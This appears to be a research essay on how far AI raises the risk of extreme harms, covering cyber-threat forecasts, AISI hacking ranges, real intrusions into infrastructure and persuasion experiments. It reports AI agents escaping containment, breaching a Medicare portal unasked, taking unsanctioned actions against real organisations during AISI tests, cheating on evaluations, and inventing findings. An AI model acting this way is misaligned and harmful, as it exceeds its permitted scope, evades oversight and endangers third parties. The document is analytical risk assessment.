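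The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, named the discovery and exploitation of software flaws as the most significant development to come. It judged that the threat to critical infrastructure or its suppliers was highly likely to increase, especially where operational technology was poorly secured. If defences did not improve, it judged it a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in that period and expected that skilled people would still be needed.

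The 2024 judgements have held up, partly because some of them were safe predictions. Losses reported to the FBI more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, which fits a growing volume of attacks, but the total does not show how much AI contributed. In 2024 the NCSC also warned that attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws ever faster, and by 2025 it said the time between disclosure and exploitation was a matter of days.

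The 2025 judgement about automation looks much weaker. Axios reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This does not strictly refute the NCSC, because something with a 25–35% chance happens fairly often, the assessment never defined "advanced", and the model belonged to a leading developer rather than a criminal gang. Still, the breach happened well before the end of the period the assessment covered. The NCSC had itself warned that technical surprise was likely.

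### The Five Eyes statement

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning on 22 June 2026, about a month before news of that breach. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) carries the names of six agency leaders, including Richard Horne, head of the NCSC. The leaders expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

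The timeline in that sentence applies only to the change in capability. The leaders did not predict a blackout within months, and they gave no probability for any particular harm. They did say that breaches will occur, and most of the statement urges company boards to improve basic security. Nobody will be able to judge whether the forecast was right, because it has no defined outcome or date. The Hugging Face breach fits it, but so would many less serious events.

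The NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027, but thirteen months later its chief executive warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months. The statement does not give the evidence for this, so controlled tests of AI hacking are a better source.

Neither the statement nor the 2025 assessment covers influence operations or autonomous weapons, so these warnings support preparation for only one of the three harms, attacks on infrastructure.

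### How much weight the estimates can bear

The Delphi panel probably leans towards worry. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. About a hundred more participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well fear it more than their colleagues do, and each participant rated the risks they had chosen to study. But they also know technical details that a general forecaster would miss.

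Security agencies have their own reasons to issue warnings. The public will blame them if an attack comes without warning, while a false alarm does them little harm. Strong warnings also help persuade companies to spend more on security. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence behind these warnings. But the NCSC's 2025 judgement on automation now seems to have understated the threat, which a simple bias towards alarm would not explain.

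Precise questions avoid some of the vagueness but can exclude closely related events. LEAP asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

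Forecasting extreme harms is hard mainly because rare events leave almost no record to learn from. If an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 20% and nothing happens, the expert may still have been right. Short-term questions offer a partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed 169 people who made predictions in 2022. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, which does not settle which group to believe about extreme risks. The median AI expert in that tournament had put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35%, and the median superforecaster had put it at 0.01%, a 35-fold difference.

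Forecasters also underestimated AI's 2025 gains on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Some failed to extend the existing trend, while others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny. The same forecasters slightly overestimated progress on a programming benchmark.

### Where experts disagree most

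In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts' typical answers on severity cluster around "substantial" harm, but the experts disagree most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. This disagreement affects the study's headline figures because they are means. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the mean is 14% while the median is still 5%. LEAP reports medians, which a single high estimate like this doesn't change. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts still accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

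Much of the disagreement is about how societies will respond. Some LEAP forecasters think a smaller disaster would push governments to act before a much larger one, and others doubt it. In the Delphi study, one expert on weapons and cyberattacks expected huge attacks that countries could recover from if they prepared, much as people in earthquake zones learn to rebuild. Another thought that by 2030 AI agents would overcome every digital defence possible today, and that only those with the money to strengthen their defences at the same rate would stand a chance.

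One expert in the study saw an overwhelmingly high potential for AI to undermine elections, but thought that transparency rules and limits on access would do much to suppress it. Another thought the damage from false information would be limited, because many people already know little about public affairs and absorb plenty of misinformation from sources such as television news.

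## Controlled tests of AI hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Its tests are probably the best public evidence of how far an AI agent can get through a network without human help, which forecasts and official warnings can only estimate.

### How a cyber range works

AISI's simplest tests are short puzzles that each involve a few skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. In a "capture-the-flag" puzzle, the model must break into the target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

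AISI also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year rather than threefold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. By that point the puzzles were too easy to measure the best models. Only six of the puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

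A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, and an attacker who cannot complete one of them may get no further. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised the puzzles because they were unrealistic, too simple and included little of the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI therefore began to build its own cyber ranges.

In each test, AISI's staff give an AI agent software tools, access to a simulated network and a goal, then let it work without help. The agent tries something, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it reaches the goal or its limit on tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On the earlier ranges, the limit was up to 100 million tokens. The same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so AISI repeats the test, usually about ten times. It then reports how many runs reached the goal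 and, on some ranges, how many steps the model completed on average.

Success depends partly on how many tokens the model can use. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and expected it to get further with more. A failed run therefore shows only that the model did not succeed within its token limit.

AISI's main range results from 2026 come from those two posts and from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

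| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal | What made the range easier than a real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | No active defenders; the agent starts with access to the network |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None | The same |
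| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No active defenders; model safeguards off; an unintended way into the internal network |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The final goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the simulation.

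Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Its ten runs in April averaged 22 steps, which means the seven that failed averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, and its successes rose from three to six. Some of that rise may be luck, since two equally good models could easily differ by three successes in ten runs. A first success is less open to this doubt, because one complete run shows that a model can finish.

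Cooling Tower is the closest of the three ranges to the blackout scenario, because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April version of Mythos Preview failed on it, but got stuck in the part of the network that held ordinary office computers, so the failure was poor evidence that the model couldn't attack operational technology. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI confirms that no model had done so before.

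In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to be of little or no help in moving between machines on a network during the two years the assessment covered. A few months after that period ended, a model was doing this unaided, though only in a simulation.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI's engineers built in the weaknesses, so each range had at least one route to the goal. No defenders responded to the agent, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

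The attempts were cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run that uses all 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Twenty hours of an expert's time would probably cost well over a thousand dollars. With open-weight models, the same run costs an estimated $46 using GLM-5.2, which gets about as far as Opus 4.5, and $1.19 using DeepSeek V4-Pro, which gets less far. AISI puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on its hacking tests.

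### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the range's security. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent's goal is to gain administrator control of the research division's computers.

On the earlier ranges, an agent only had to find a route the designers had left open. Zero Energy's designers tried to leave none, so an agent had to discover weaknesses they had missed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models found them by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

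Between 10 and 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 runs, and it reached the goal in all of them. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty, so the true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the lack of a twelfth success to an unrelated infrastructure fault. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

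| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach the goal | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |
| Fastest run reported | | 5 hours 18 minutes, about $50 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these figures do not reflect what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test does not show that anyone could aim the public model at a real company and get in. But it does show what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole a copy that lacked them.

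The simulated computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. The attack usually takes 15 hours, and an alert security team might notice and stop it in that time. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the newest security updates.

AISI also set up the network incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers meant to block them. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time, so the mistake is unlikely to explain the gap between the models. However, the test measured what an agent can do once it can reach the inside of a network, and it provides much weaker evidence that an agent could break in from outside.

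Some of the other differences could make a real company either easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It also lacked real users to deceive and the neglected old systems that build up in a real company, both of which often help attackers. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

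Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's finding, since "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection and nobody was defending Zero Energy. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. A range without active defenders gives little information about evasion, so AISI's results may show the models at their strongest.

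### Helping people and writing plans

Ranges like these measure what a model does alone. A criminal gang might instead use a model as an assistant, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes an experiment with people at several levels of skill, half of whom had AI tools. On three complete simulated attacks, AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people succeeded. The study was small, so it could have missed a real benefit. It is also a poor guide to what a gang could do now, because its models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025 and are far weaker than those AISI tested in late 2026.

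In October 2026, Frenos, a company that sells security services, tested ten AI models on planning attacks on industrial systems. The models made 2,520 attempts at complete plans. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same ones or tell how they compare with the current frontier. The company also has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious. The study's main limit is that it tested plans, not execution. A plan that looks complete can fail when the real equipment differs from what the planner assumed, and an agent that writes good plans may be bad at recovering when one goes wrong. Cooling Tower is better evidence for this reason, even though Mythos Preview made far fewer attempts at it.

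### The July 2026 incident

During AISI hacking tests from 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents took what AISI's *Incident Report* describes as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Staff ran several models a total of 122 times on two challenges. They deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, as a real attacker would have, and disabled some of the models' safety filters.

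AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs, or about one run in twelve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. A single run could include several actions, so these totals are a poor measure of how often each model misbehaves. The attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, harmed nobody, according to a passage from its technical report that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

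Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone outside the test, so one of the four conditions for harm, a malicious user, was not needed. Still, AISI's staff had given them a hacking task, loosened their restraints and connected them to the internet. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. An ordinary company that uses an agent to sort invoices would do far less to prompt such behaviour. It is hard to believe that AISI staged the incident as publicity for developers' products, a possibility that Out-Law says some commentators raised about such incidents. AISI is a government body that sells no models, and it had to admit that its own monitoring had let the behaviour go on for days.

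AISI responded reasonably quickly once it noticed the problem. Its staff saw unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July, and Cyber Daily reports that they began investigating within an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring test runs in real time and reassessed how it designs them, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It has since resumed most of its testing.

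Better containment protects the public from the tests but does not change how the models behave. In September, AISI found that, in simulations with no real victims, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target through one of its suppliers.

In July AISI had also reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score, because a model that gets the answer through a loophole may lack the skill the test is supposed to measure. It is also a safety concern, because a model that ignores the rules of a test may do the same when given real work.

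### From a range to a working utility

An attacker can repeat an attempt on a range as often as the budget allows, and the network starts afresh each time. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing an attack like Cooling Tower and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Attempts against a single utility would not be independent, because the operators might notice the first failure, close the way in and search for anything the intruder left behind. The 97% figure applies better to an attacker who tries ten poorly monitored utilities once each and doesn't care which attack succeeds.

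A utility's machinery is another obstacle. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and those cases differed in whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. An AI agent could get some of this knowledge from manuals, but it would still have to learn how the particular plant was built and how its staff had altered it over the years.

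An experiment on real hardware supports this but also gives some cause for concern. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to help adapt an attack from one model of industrial controller to another. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records that the work still required significant human guidance and accidentally destroyed a device. Breaking a simulated controller is harmless, but a clumsy agent inside a real plant could do damage that even the attacker didn't intend.

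Utilities also have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked. Many run equipment that is decades old and hard to update without interrupting the service, and a small water company may have nobody watching its network at night. Such utilities can be easier targets than a well-built research range. But AISI's test ends when the agent reaches its goal, and a utility's staff can still restore the supply after that point.

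## Recorded intrusions into infrastructure

AISI's test networks had no defenders, customers or real pumps, so the record of attacks on real utilities is a better guide to how often intrusions cause disruption and how long it lasts. The record is much less useful for judging what AI contributes, because the most serious cases involved no AI and the evidence about AI in later cases usually comes from a single company or agency whose findings outsiders cannot check.

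### What hackers did without AI

On 23 December 2015, Russian hackers cut the supply from three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours. The hackers had spent months inside the companies' networks. Staff restored power by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. On 17 December 2016, a second attack disabled a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the electricity the city was using at the time. That outage lasted roughly an hour. This time malicious software sent the commands to the equipment automatically, so automated sabotage of a power grid predates modern AI.

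NotPetya did far more financial damage. Russian military hackers released this self-spreading program against Ukrainian companies in June 2017, and it made the data on infected computers unrecoverable. It soon spread beyond Ukraine and crippled multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, which is ten times the sum in California's law but far less than the hundreds of billions in the 2023 definition of extreme harm.

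American agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state, had kept access to some communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The group has caused no known outage. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that US officials fear China would use this access in a conflict, such as an invasion of Taiwan. China denies involvement. *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Microsoft detected a hack of a water system in Guam in late 2022, and that US intelligence agencies later attributed it to China.

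Russia and China had skilled hackers and plenty of time to prepare. AI would matter most if it let attackers with neither the skill nor the time achieve similar results, or if it let the same hackers attack many more targets at once. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have at least a suspected link to AI.

| Case | AI's reported part | Service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, made public in November 2025 | 80–90% of the hacking work | None |
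| Australian Medicare data portal, June 2026 | An AI agent acted without an attacker | None reported |
| US water utilities, from July 2026 | None confirmed | Low pressure and some flooding, with service back within hours in the best-documented cases |
| US industrial controllers, August 2026 | Writing attack tools | None recorded |
| Swiss companies and infrastructure operators, November 2026 | Finding weaknesses, then planning and carrying out the attack | No major outage |

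### Anthropic's espionage case

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The hackers were seeking information, and the attacks did not disrupt any services.

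Claude also made mistakes that must have slowed the hackers down. Anthropic admitted that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic first announced that Claude had sent thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

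Several security researchers were unconvinced, partly because Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders search their own networks for the same hackers. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, thought the attackers had done nothing new. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that hackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. AISI has since watched several models complete long attacks unaided, which weakens Tentler's doubt. The complaint about missing evidence still stands, because the abilities of better models in 2026 are not evidence of what happened in 2025.

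The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work is good evidence that it took over most of the routine labour, but weaker evidence that the hackers could have been amateurs. If a campaign has 1,000 steps and people handle 150 of them, AI has done 85% of the work by that count, but those 150 steps might include choosing the victims and deciding what to steal. Anthropic could also see only the work that passed through its own service, so its logs would not include the hours that people spent elsewhere, for instance on building the system that directed Claude.

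### A breach with no attacker

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though nobody had set out to attack the portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), by the news site Information Age, reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

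AI's role is clearer here than in any of the other cases because no human hacker was involved. The breach is also the clearest real example of harm from an AI system acting without being asked. The case for that risk had previously rested largely on tests and arguments. Still, breaching a data portal is much less serious than breaching the controls of a power station. The three-month delay may be the more worrying part, since an operator who does not know about an intrusion cannot look for its effects.

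### The water intrusions of summer 2026

Between 26 and 28 July 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, several Minnesota towns reported trouble with their water plants. In Braham, a town of about 1,700, a pump at the treatment plant stopped. McLaughlin reports that workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours, while the town drew on a storage tank.

Similar reports soon came from other states. On 30 July, CISA (2026) urged water companies to disconnect their exposed controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, from the internet. By 4 August, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) had reported attacks in at least 12 states. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* cites a *New York Times* report that at least 100 municipalities had found signs of malicious activity, though some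 of those cases may be unrelated. A later map by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used only public reports and gives a smaller total. The state figures in Small Wars Journal's summary of the map, *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota.

The attacks affected the water supply in some places. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, records loss of pressure and flooding. The worst case was in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where attackers locked operators out and shut down a pumping station. Pressure fell, and the utility told people to boil their water. Straight Arrow reports that the utility restored service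 to its nearly 300,000 customers within hours. That is more customers than lost power in Ukraine in 2015, but a few hours of low pressure and boiling water are much easier to live with than a blackout.

CSIS rated the Georgia attack "medium" and every other one lower. ABC News found no widespread disruption to supply or treatment, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, said officials had no evidence of unsafe drinking water. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah writes that switching quickly to manual control and backup water prevented severe effects. She includes flooding among the effects avoided, which overstates what the response prevented, given what utilities told the FBI.

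Iran is the main suspect in the Minnesota attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that US intelligence agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and according to CSIS, a group believed to have ties to the Guard claimed responsibility. In early August, however, officials who had heard the federal assessment still regarded it as preliminary.

No public evidence establishes that the water attackers used AI, and the FBI's notice does not mention it. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) linked AI to the attacks by reporting that hackers were using an AI-generated tool against a device with a key role in them. But that tool targeted Siemens controllers, whereas the FBI had seen the water attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers. The same hackers may have been behind both, since US agencies had already accused Iranian-affiliated groups of targeting devices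 from several manufacturers.

The attackers hardly needed AI. Shah describes basic methods that exploited very weak defences, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation. AI could have helped the hackers attack more towns at once, but an ordinary script could have done the same. Hackers linked to Iran had already broken into a water plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April, describes disruptions in several sectors before the summer wave. About 80% of American water systems lack even basic cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026).

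Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not remember another campaign that had affected operations at so many targets at once. Sabin also relays a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant at around the same time and shut it down for four days. Britain's wider electricity supply was unaffected, and nobody has publicly linked that attack to AI either.

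### AI-written tools for industrial controllers

The warning about Siemens controllers is the strongest official evidence that attackers have used AI to attack operational technology. Five US agencies issued the warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), on 19 August 2026. They reported that hackers were using AI to write attack tools from public information and disguising the tools as ordinary monitoring software. The most frequent targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

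The agencies thought the hackers were probably gathering information and refining their tools so that they could disrupt equipment later. They recorded no loss of service. Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that they did not name the attackers. They also did not explain how they knew that AI had written the tools, but they wrote that AI greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to make them.

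Siemens said the advisory described no new flaws in its controllers, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. The company attributed the danger to new ways of exploiting poorly configured devices. Experts whom Sabin interviewed agreed that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers break in. One, Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks, said hackers might once have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before attacking it. AI shortens that study, but not the time it takes to learn how a particular plant is built.

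Brian Proctor, an industrial security specialist who runs Frenos, the company that tested AI attack plans, was more alarmed. He told Greig that the activity was the first half of an attack on physical equipment and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". He is probably right about short disruptions. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers prepared for months but needed little time to start the blackout. His claim probably doesn't apply to breaking equipment so badly that repairs take weeks.

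At least one group has already used AI to try to reach such equipment. In spring 2026, Dragos described an attempt on the industrial systems of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, according to *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры* (Antipov, 2026). The attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025 that was already old by then.

### The Swiss cases

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first attacks by AI agents on companies and infrastructure operators. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes agents that search for weaknesses, choose tools, assess the results, and plan and carry out the next steps. The agents are publicly available software that security staff also use to test their own networks. The number of such agents accessible online had almost doubled since October.

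The Swiss agency first announced that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that four of the five confirmed attacks had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). Three of the targets were infrastructure operators, and the attackers got into two of them. Schütz reported no major outages. Antipov adds that there was no information to suggest the attackers had reached industrial control systems, so they probably only got into office networks.

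Four successes in five recorded attempts is not a reliable measure of how often AI agents succeed, because victims are much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Some failures may also look like the automated probing that every internet-connected computer receives. The agents relied on weak passwords and known flaws, so the Swiss cases suggest that less advanced fully automated attacks are already happening, but do not clearly contradict the British judgement of 2025 that advanced ones were unlikely by 2027.

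Swiss infrastructure operators have to report attacks to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which received 200 reports in the first half of 2026, or about eight a week (NCSC, *Hot topics*, 2026). Three AI cases within a few days is noticeable at that rate, but the period is too short to estimate reliably what share of attacks involve AI. Britain's cyber agency also handled 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May, according to Computer Weekly. Confirmed AI cases are few compared with either total, but nobody knows how many of the other attacks involved AI that investigators missed.

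### Why AI's share is hard to establish

It can be hard for a victim to tell whether an intruder used AI. The victim sees the traffic reaching its network and the files the intruder leaves behind, but a tool written by a model can look just like one written by a person. An attack's speed is a clue, though hackers automated their attacks long before they had AI agents. Investigators may need the hackers' own computers, or records from the company that supplied the AI, to confirm that AI was used.

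Even a perfect record of who did what would not show what would have happened without AI, which is the more important question. Suppose a model did 90% of the work in an attack on a water plant that had never changed its default password. The hackers might have managed the same attack alone in an extra afternoon, in which case AI contributed little. AI could contribute far more to another attack by doing only 5% of the work, if that included the one step that nobody in the group understood.

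The people who report these cases also have reasons to emphasize or downplay AI's role. A developer that catches hackers shows that it is vigilant and that its model is powerful. A security company can sell protection against a new threat. An operator would probably rather attribute a breach to advanced AI than to an old password. Governments may know more than they publish, as the classified work behind the Iranian attribution suggests.

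Developers' reports can also miss attacks that use open-weight models. Anthropic could study the espionage campaign because the hackers sent their requests through its service. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer receives nothing, so it has no logs to examine and no account to close. If open-weight models are still as close to the frontier as AISI found, hackers can now privately run models about as capable as the leading ones of spring or early summer 2026. The Swiss agency did not name the models behind the agents it described, and their developers may know nothing about the attacks.

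This gap probably skews the record towards careless hackers, because developers miss the careful ones who avoid monitored services. If bans push more hackers towards open-weight models, developers could report fewer cases even as attacks increase.

### How reassuring is the lack of a mass outage?

No cyberattack, with or without AI, has left a whole region without power for days. Eleven years have passed since the first Ukrainian blackout, which is some evidence that such an attack is hard or that few attackers want to carry it out. But most of those years came before AI agents could do much hacking. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network until April 2026.

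Eight months without a long regional blackout are compatible with a very serious threat from AI as well as a negligible one. If AI had raised the true rate of such blackouts to one every four years, and they occurred at random, the chance of seeing none in eight months would be e^(−0.25 × 8/12), or about 85%. Even at one a year, the chance would be about 51%.

Outages may also be rare partly because some attackers have chosen to wait. Volt Typhoon kept its access for years without switching anything off, so a count of outages would have missed it. Small Wars Journal gives two readings of the water attacks. Iran may have held back, sending a warning while saving worse attacks for later, or it may have done about as much as it could. The short disruptions are reassuring only under the second reading, and the public evidence does not settle which reading is correct.

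The speed of recovery is more encouraging, because it does not depend on what the attackers intended. Braham's workers got the water flowing again without knowing who had stopped the pump or whether AI was involved. But they had only one small plant and a full storage tank to draw on. A power company that lost control of hundreds of substations at once would have to send crews to many of them, and might not have enough people who still know how to run them by hand.

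## Experiments on AI persuasion

Persuasion experiments can show what would have happened without AI, because researchers randomly assign who talks to a persuasive chatbot. Investigators can rarely determine this after a network intrusion. The experiments are a weaker guide to elections, because voters, unlike participants, aren't paid to argue with a chatbot.

### How the experiments work

In the standard design, participants first rate how far they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to two groups. One group has a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while a control group chats about something non-political. Everyone then rates the statement again. If agreement ends at 52 on average in the first group and 43 in the control group, the persuasion effect is 9 points. Random assignment should make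 the groups alike in everything except the conversation. Some researchers contact participants again weeks later to see whether the effect has lasted.

An effect of 9 points may come from many participants moving a little, rather than from 9% of people switching sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees with the statement.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Probably the largest experiments of this kind appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made a difference:

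| Change | Extra persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different training by OpenAI | 3.5 points |
| Training open-weight models specifically to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Asking for facts and evidence, instead of simply asking the model to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

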